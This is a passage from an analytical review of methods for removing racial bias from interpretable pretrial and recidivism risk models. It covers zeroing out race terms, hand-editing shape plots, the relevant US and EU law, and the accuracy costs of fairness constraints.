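| Averaged over race | 70.4 / 72.2 / 74.3% | 8.40 / 10.23 / 12.60% |
| Fitted to white defendants | 70.3 / 71.8 / 74.5% | 8.42 / 10.29 / 12.90% |

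Leaving race out accounts for most of the change. At a 50 percent release rate, leaving it out raises the Black share by 5.9 points, and averaging over race adds another 0.9 points. Neither step reduces accuracy much, partly because the models already predict poorly. Even the model that includes race explains only 4.5 percent of the variance in failures to appear.

Yang and Dobbie calculate that at a 50 percent release rate, averaging over race instead of leaving it out would have released 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years and led to 76 more failures to appear. They seem to have multiplied the differences in percentages by all 379,048 cases, although only half of those defendants would be released. If so, the correct figures are about 1,700 and 38. Either way, the additional failures are few compared with the additional releases.

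The white-only model is harder to assess because its effect depended on the outcome Yang and Dobbie predicted. When they predicted failures to appear, it released a slightly smaller share of Black defendants than the model trained without race, at a 70 percent release rate. When they predicted new arrests instead, it added more than twice as many releases of Black defendants as averaging over race did.

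The coefficients of the model trained only on white defendants also differ considerably from those of the other models. A property charge raises predicted risk by 2.6 points in this model but lowers it by 1.3 points in the model trained on both groups. Black defendants had an average of 1.9 past failures to appear, compared with 0.9 for white defendants, so the model often extrapolates to records that few white defendants have. This would be even riskier with a flexible additive model, whose curves are poorly constrained where data are sparse.

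All these results come from defendants whom judges released. The relationships between features and missed court dates could differ among detained defendants.

### Editing terms by hand

An additive model also lets users edit part of a term instead of deleting all of it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free program for editing shape plots in a web browser. The user can select a stretch of a curve and drag it up or down, level it with the score at one end, or join its ends with a straight line. Another tool makes the stretch rise or fall without reversing direction, while changing it as little as possible. A deletion tool removes the effect of the selected values.

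Their example of deletion comes from a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, in which asthma lowered the predicted risk, probably because patients with asthma received earlier and more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent those patients home, so the team set the effect of asthma to zero. They describe this as a cautious first step, because asthma might actually raise the risk. Setting the effect of race to zero has the same limitation, since zero is a convenient value that the data do not show to be correct.

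After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy for everyone, for the people whose scores changed, or for a group such as women. It also lists features that are unusually distributed among the affected people. When the team raised the predicted risk of the oldest pneumonia patients, the program showed that most of them were women. An edit to the age curve of a recidivism model could also affect racial groups unequally. The program saves every version with a note on the reason for the change, so an auditor could reconstruct what a developer did.

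Overall accuracy is a poor check on bad edits. The edit for the oldest patients lowered it by only 0.0004 but caused two new errors among the 28 affected patients in the sample. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) add in *GAM CHANGER* that the program displays pairwise terms as heat maps or grids, so anyone removing race would need to check those displays as well as the race plot.

In the 2022 paper's user study, seven data scientists each spent about an hour editing a model of loan repayment. On a seven-point scale, they gave the program an average of 6.1 for ease of use and 7.0 for enjoyment, and all seven gave the deletion tool the top rating. The researchers recruited them from an additive-model library's online forum, and all of them already built such models at work, so people new to shape plots might find the program harder to use.

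The participants disagreed about what to edit. In the loan model, applicants with almost no debt appeared less likely to repay than those with a little. Five participants found this plausible, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one to keep the curve simple and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another would not change it without asking a finance expert.

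One participant preferred retraining to editing by hand because it seemed more objective. Another worried about misuse: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot stop a user from adding bias deliberately, and they call for guidelines and for research on auditing edited models.

### Whether people read the plots correctly

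The GAM Changer study measured whether people liked the program, not whether they understood the plots. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied understanding by observing 11 data scientists and surveying 197 more, who used either an additive model's plots or SHAP values. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed.

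A race plot is easy to misread in ways that affect the decision to zero out the race term. A user might take a flat plot as proof that the groups score equally, or take a group's distance from zero as its disadvantage. Judges and defense lawyers would probably need more help reading the plots than the data scientists in both studies, who build models for a living.

### The law on race in training data

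In the United States, a score used by a court must satisfy the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which limits how government may treat people differently by race. Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to most government decisions that classify individuals by race. Employment and credit laws similarly ban disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of race.

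Keeping a race term active when the model scores defendants is legally very risky. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court said it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that a defendant is dangerous because of his race. Training with race and then setting the term to zero differs because two defendants who differ only in race get the same score.

Yang and Dobbie argue that correcting a model this way should be lawful. They note that courts do not apply strict scrutiny to some official uses of race, such as the census and police descriptions of suspects. The corrected model uses race only to keep race from affecting anyone's score. They distinguish this correction from setting a different risk threshold for each group, which they think would probably be unlawful even if it were more accurate.

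Prince and Schwarcz list models of this kind among the possible remedies for proxy discrimination, but say that the process "explicitly discriminates with respect to membership in a legally protected group". Yang and Dobbie reject that description. *Race-Aware Algorithms* supports them more generally, arguing that efforts to reduce bias do not trigger special scrutiny merely because they take race into account, and that a court must first find disparate treatment or a racial classification.

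Yang and Dobbie wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-based university admissions. The Court objected that the programs lacked measurable goals and an end point, relied on stereotypes and used race against some applicants. Fagan explains in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* that helping one applicant because of race necessarily hurts another when places are limited. The Court also warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

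The ruling concerned admissions and did not decide whether a designer may use race only in training. Supporters of zeroing out the race term can argue that it removes race from decisions, as the Court demanded, and does not aim for a particular racial balance. An opponent could answer that a designer who chooses a model after seeing its racial effects is using race to change who goes free. The opponent could also say that releases, like admissions, are limited if a jail has to hold a fixed share of defendants.

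The opponent's argument would be strongest if the score were already in use and its results prompted the edit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had violated employment law by discarding a promotion exam after seeing that no Black candidates would qualify for immediate promotion. A designer who commits to zeroing out the race term before seeing any results would be in a better position.

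Leaving race out of training does not remove all legal risk. Fagan notes that using features correlated with race is generally lawful, but that decision-makers may not use them to disguise reliance on race, and that no clear legal test distinguishes the two. State law may add requirements. New York's 2019 bail reform requires pretrial risk assessments to be public, validated and free of racial bias. A court would have to decide whether a remaining gap like the 0.30 counts as bias.

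EU data protection law generally restricts the processing of data on racial or ethnic origin. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for assessing the risk of reoffending. They may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

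Training with race to measure its effect and then zero it out appears to fit that purpose, but a developer would have to show that a less intrusive method would not work. Age and sex are not on the EU's list of specially protected data, so their terms do not need the exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. It also proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

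## Correcting the features that still carry race

In the running example, zeroing out the race term leaves a group gap of 0.30, because a larger share of group 1 lives in the neighborhood. To shrink that gap too, an analyst can transform the features, penalize the gap during training, re-weight the finished terms or change the outcome the model predicts.

### Transforming the features

Johndrow and Lum replace every feature with a version that carries no information about race, and then train an ordinary model on the new features. For a single feature such as age, the procedure has two steps:

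1. Find the person's rank within their own racial group, for example older than 70 percent of it.
2. Replace the person's age with the age at that same rank in the whole file.

Every group then has the same distribution of ages. Matching ranks changes people's values less than any other way of achieving this. Counts such as prior offenses have many ties, so the procedure breaks them at random. If 30 percent of a group have no prior offenses, each of those people gets a random rank between 0 and 30 percent.

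Features adjusted separately can still reveal race in combination, so Johndrow and Lum adjust them in sequence: age, prior offenses, three counts of juvenile charges, and sex. From the second feature on, a regression model estimates each person's rank among people of the same race who have the same adjusted values for the earlier features. The procedure uses random draws, so they create 50 versions of the data and average the predictions.

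On the Broward data, the groups' distributions of predicted risk became nearly identical, and a random forest's AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The error rates below use a 50 percent cutoff.

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, original features | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| False positive rate, transformed features | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Recorded outcome among those labeled high risk, original | 71% | 67% | 66% |
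| Recorded outcome among those labeled high risk, transformed | 75% | 63% | 65% |

The false positive rates moved closer together, but white defendants now have the highest rate. The meaning of the high-risk label also now differs more between groups, because a larger share of the Black defendants who receive it have a recorded outcome.

The shape plots become harder to interpret because the horizontal axis no longer shows facts about a person. Suppose a Black defendant with five prior offenses and a white defendant with two both rank at the 70th percentile of their groups, and the 70th percentile of the whole file is three. Both appear on the plot at three. The correction also changes sex. If 85 percent of one group and 80 percent of the file are men, each version of the data recodes about 6 percent of that group's men as women. Johndrow and Lum note that adjusting each feature separately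 makes the results easier to interpret, since each feature becomes a race-adjusted version of itself. But in their simulation, separate adjustments still left one group with many more very high predictions.

The method also needs to know a defendant's race at the moment of scoring, which zeroing out does not. In the running example, it recodes 37.5 percent of group 1's residents as living outside the neighborhood and 37.5 percent of group 0's outsiders as living inside, so that half of each group counts as inside. A model trained on the recoded feature has a neighborhood coefficient of only 0.20. Averaged over many random versions, the scores are:

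| | Race term zeroed out | Transformed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, outside the neighborhood | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| Group 0, in the neighborhood | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Group 1, outside the neighborhood | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Group 1, in the neighborhood | 0.70 | 0.475 |
| Group gap | 0.30 | 0 |

After the correction, two neighbors of different races get different scores, which makes the method legally riskier than zeroing out the feature. Much of the flattening comes from randomly recoding a feature that has only two values. Age would flatten much less because it has many values.

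The result also depends on how well the regression models fit, and Johndrow and Lum advise against automating that step.

### Penalizing the gap during training

A designer can instead leave the features alone and train the model to minimize

prediction error + λ × (a measure of the group gap),

where a larger λ puts more weight on equality.

Suppose the analyst in the running example leaves race out, uses the squared gap as the measure and sets λ to 1. The neighborhood coefficient falls from 0.74 to 0.30, and the gap falls from 0.444 to 0.18. With a very large λ, the neighborhood plot becomes flat.

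If race stays among the features, a very large λ instead leaves the neighborhood coefficient at 0.50 and moves the race coefficient from +0.40 to −0.30, just enough to cancel the neighborhood's contribution to the gap. Closing the gap this way is more accurate, raising the mean squared error by 0.12, compared with 0.16 when race is left out. But the race plot now shows group 1 below group 0, so a reader who doesn't know about the penalty could conclude that group 1 has the lower risk.

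Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, applied a penalty of this kind to the explainable boosting machine. Their objective is

(1 − AUC) + λ × DP,

where DP is the absolute difference between two groups' shares of positive predictions at a cutoff of 50 percent. They applied it only to census data on income, with sex as the protected attribute, and did not test it on crime data. The AUC was 0.928, against 0.929 for the ordinary EBM. The average absolute contribution of sex fell from 0.437 to 0.140, which moved it from the fourth most important feature to the tenth.

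This result is weaker than it looks. The penalty only guides a search over training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of rounds, and does not enter the fitting of the terms. The search also chooses λ, between 0 and 5, and it favors weak penalties because any given model has its best objective value at λ = 0.

A smaller sex term doesn't mean the gap shrank either. One setting controls how often training picks the most useful feature next instead of rotating through them all. Chang and colleagues' best-first EBM, which always picks the most useful feature, showed little effect of sex on the Broward data even without a fairness penalty. The search over settings may have flattened the sex plot by moving the effect of sex into correlated features.

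### Re-weighting the terms of a trained model

Retraining a large model for every value of λ is slow. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, adjust a finished model instead. One of their methods multiplies each feature's contribution by its own factor. For an additive model without pairwise terms, the new score is

β′ + (1 − θ₁)f₁(x₁) + … + (1 − θ_K)f_K(x_K).

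The term stays the same if θ is 0 and disappears if θ is 1. Zeroing out is therefore the special case in which θ is 1 for race and 0 for every other term.

To choose the θs, Franks and Miroshnikov minimize the prediction error plus ω times the distance between the two groups' score distributions. For predicted probabilities, this distance is the difference between the groups' shares above a cutoff, averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, so it covers any cutoff a court might adopt. A share jumps whenever someone's score crosses the cutoff, so they replace the jump with a smooth curve, which allows software to adjust the θs gradually. Repeating this for several values of ω gives a range of models, from the most accurate to the most equal. The analyst needs race data to choose the θs, but the finished model doesn't use race.

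Each curve on the shape plots keeps its outline but becomes taller or shorter. In the running example, with race zeroed out, setting θ to 0.4 for neighborhood lowers that feature's coefficient from 0.50 to 0.30 and the gap from 0.30 to 0.18.

With several features, the most efficient way to close the gap may not make sense. Suppose prior offenses raise group 1's average score by 0.2 and another feature lowers it by 0.1. Doubling the second feature's effect would close the gap, as would halving the first's, but nothing in the data suggests that the second feature matters twice as much. A θ above 1 would turn a curve upside down. An analyst can prevent both problems by restricting θ to values between 0 and 1.

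Using one factor per feature is also imprecise, because it shrinks the whole age curve even if only part of it widens the gap. In two artificial data sets with five features, Franks and Miroshnikov got clearly better trade-offs between accuracy and equality by re-weighting 40 combinations of the model's decision trees. They can also subtract a straight line or a polynomial in each feature, which changes the shape of the curves but keeps the model additive.

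In *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025) train a second model and add its output to the first model's score. They train the second model to keep the total close to the original score, with a penalty when a person's race is easy to guess from the total. This training does not use recorded outcomes. On COMPAS data, the original model rated people in one racial group low risk 0.70 times as often as people in the other. After the adjustment, the ratio was 1.01 and accuracy had fallen from 66.3 to 65.8 percent. A single model trained with the same penalty had an accuracy of 65.9 percent.

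Eberhard and colleagues used boosted trees for both models. If both were additive, an auditor could plot the original terms beside the adjustments and see exactly how the correction changed each feature's contribution to the prediction.

### Correcting or replacing the recorded outcome

All of these methods leave the recorded outcome unchanged. If the problem is that police record one group's offenses more often, correcting the outcome is more direct.

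In the earlier invented example, both groups reoffend at a rate of 50 percent, but the recorded rates are 40 percent for group 1 and 30 percent for group 0. If the analyst knew that police record 80 percent of reoffenders in group 1 and 60 percent in group 0, they could work out that 10 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0 reoffended without an arrest. Among people with a recorded outcome of 0, that is one in six in group 1 and two in seven in group 0. The analyst could replace those zeros with 0.17 in group 1 and 0.29 in group 0 and retrain. The difference in the race term would then fall from 0.44 to zero. A careful correction would also vary these numbers with the other features, since someone with a long record is probably more likely to have reoffended undetected.

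Arrest data don't contain the recording rates, and the corrected race difference is sensitive to them. It is +0.29 if police actually record 70 percent of group 1's reoffenders and −0.22 if they record 90 percent. An analyst without good outside evidence of the rates should show the race plot under several assumed rates.

The alternative is to predict something that policing distorts less. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that courts mainly want to know about violent crime, so arrests for any offense are the wrong target. They would avoid drug arrests altogether, citing figures that Black people make up 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of drug arrests. But new violent charges are less than half as common as new charges of any kind in the Broward data, so every curve becomes less certain. A model can also predict convictions, as Wang and colleagues did in Kentucky, though convictions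 may also be biased.

Changing the outcome that the model predicts changes every shape plot. If the race difference shrinks after the analyst drops drug arrests from the outcome, that is consistent with biased drug enforcement, but it could also mean that the groups differ less in violent offending than in other offending.

### Reading the plots after a correction

Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, studied how a fairness constraint changes which features appear important. They trained four kinds of model on COMPAS data with nine features, then retrained them under equalized odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates for Black people and everyone else. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value before and after retraining and compared the two rankings using rank correlation,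 where 1 means the order did not change.

| Model | Rank correlation, before and after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 75% | 74% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.88 | 74% | 73% |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 74% | 72% |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 74% | 65% |

Across the four models, the constraint reduced the larger of the two gaps in error rates from between 0.31 and 0.40 to between 0.03 and 0.07. The ranking from logistic regression, the only additive model, barely changed. The changes in ranking also differed by race. In the random forest, the correlation between the rankings before and after the constraint was 0.72 for Black defendants and 0.87 for everyone else.

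Anderson and Visweswaran call many of the rankings significantly different, but their test doesn't support that wording. They tested whether the two rankings are correlated, and reported a difference whenever they couldn't rule out zero correlation at a strict threshold. With nine features, even a correlation of 0.88 doesn't meet that threshold. They also didn't measure how much the rankings change when a model is retrained without a constraint, and that variation could account for part of the instability in the neural network.

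A stable ranking can also hide changes in the curves. If a correction halves every term, the order of importance stays the same. The ranking also doesn't show whether a term has reversed, as the race term does in the penalized running example, because average absolute importance ignores direction.

After a correction, a shape plot still shows exactly how the model computes a score, but it no longer estimates how a feature relates to the recorded outcome. A flattened curve for prior offenses, for example, may reflect the penalty used in the correction rather than the data. Auditors therefore need the original plots to look for bias and the corrected plots to see how the model treats defendants.

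### What fairness costs in accuracy

A constraint cannot improve a model's best fit to the outcome it is trained on. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote a 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who concluded that under common definitions of fairness "one must in theory sacrifice some degree of public safety." On the COMPAS data, the measured loss is usually small. It was 0.01 in AUC for Johndrow and Lum, half a percentage point of accuracy for Eberhard and colleagues, and one or two points for three of Anderson and Visweswaran's four models.

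Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that even these losses overstate how much the corrections reduce accuracy. One reason is that many equally accurate models usually exist, so a designer can often find a less discriminatory one without losing accuracy. Their main reason is that accuracy here is measured against arrests. If arrests exaggerate Black defendants' offending, a model that is worse at predicting arrests may be better at predicting actual offending.

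The logic is sound, but it depends on how biased the arrests are. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could overcorrect, and say it doesn't reduce safety if the correction is no larger than the bias. They can't tell from their own data whether the correction meets that condition.

The paper reports that Black defendants receive COMPAS risk scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people. It later describes the same numbers as a gap in recidivism rates, and treats their similarity to a racial gap in pretrial detention as a strong indication that biased arrests are the cause. But the estimates measure COMPAS scores, not re-arrest, and a gap in those scores is not direct evidence of whether police arrest people fairly.

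The paper uses three methods: weighting people so that the groups resemble each other, matching similar people, and a causal forest, which compares the races within many small sets of similar people. All three require data on everything that affects the score and differs by race. The paper says the estimates control for criminal history, but its list of variables has no count of prior arrests or charges. The list includes sex, birth year, marital status, legal and custody status, and a recommended supervision level, which may itself be based on the COMPAS score. Prior offenses are a major input to COMPAS and are correlated with race, so differences in criminal records could explain much of the 12 to 19 percent.

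The unit of the estimates, which run from 0.124 to 0.190, is also unclear. If the outcome was a yes-or-no high-risk rating, they are differences of about 12 to 19 percentage points. If it was the ten-point score, they are only 3 to 5 percent of the average score of 3.6. The data also have 60,789 rows divided equally among three COMPAS scales, so most assessments probably appear three times, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

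Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS ratings. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be high risk in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The researchers attribute this amplification to a biased outcome, but a cutoff can produce it even when the outcome is fair. Suppose 60 percent of people with long records and 20 percent of people with short records are high risk, whatever their race, and three quarters of group 1 and one quarter of group 0 have long records. The true rates are then 50 percent for group 1 and 30 percent for group 0, a ratio of 1.7. A model with a 50 percent cutoff labels everyone with a long record high risk and everyone else low risk, so the predicted rates are 75 and 25 percent, a ratio of 3. The predicted probabilities would still average 50 and 30 percent.

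Demographic parity reduced the model's accuracy at reproducing COMPAS ratings by 31 percent for Black people and 5 percent for others. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then compared the predictions with re-arrests, using data that corrected the surplus of recidivists Barenstein had found. Their counts for Black and other defendants total 1,244 people. Each constrained model has its own unconstrained baseline.

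| | Baseline | Demographic parity | Baseline | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated low risk | 75.9% | 98.2% | 65.4% | 82.4% |
| Re-arrested but rated low risk | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Not re-arrested but rated high risk | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Correct predictions | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

The demographic parity model treats the races alike by rating almost everyone low risk. Rating everyone low risk would be correct 64.5 percent of the time, so the model has lost nearly all its value as a predictor. It is a poor test of how much predictive accuracy fairness requires giving up, especially since Johndrow and Lum equalized the distributions of predicted risk with almost no loss of accuracy.

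The equalized odds model is better evidence for Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's position because it loses only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. But accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. If a court used this model and released everyone rated low risk, it would free 102 more people who were not re-arrested and 110 more who were. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad unnecessary detention is compared with a new offense, and on how many of the 110 were re-arrested for serious crimes.

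Whether lost accuracy matters also depends on the type of crime. For drug offenses, the evidence that arrests overstate racial differences in offending is fairly strong, so a model that predicts arrests somewhat less accurately may still predict offending just as well. For violent offenses, Fogliato and colleagues found that incidents with white offenders led to arrest at least as often as those with Black offenders. A constraint that lowers Black defendants' relative scores for violent offenses could therefore move predictions further from actual offending.
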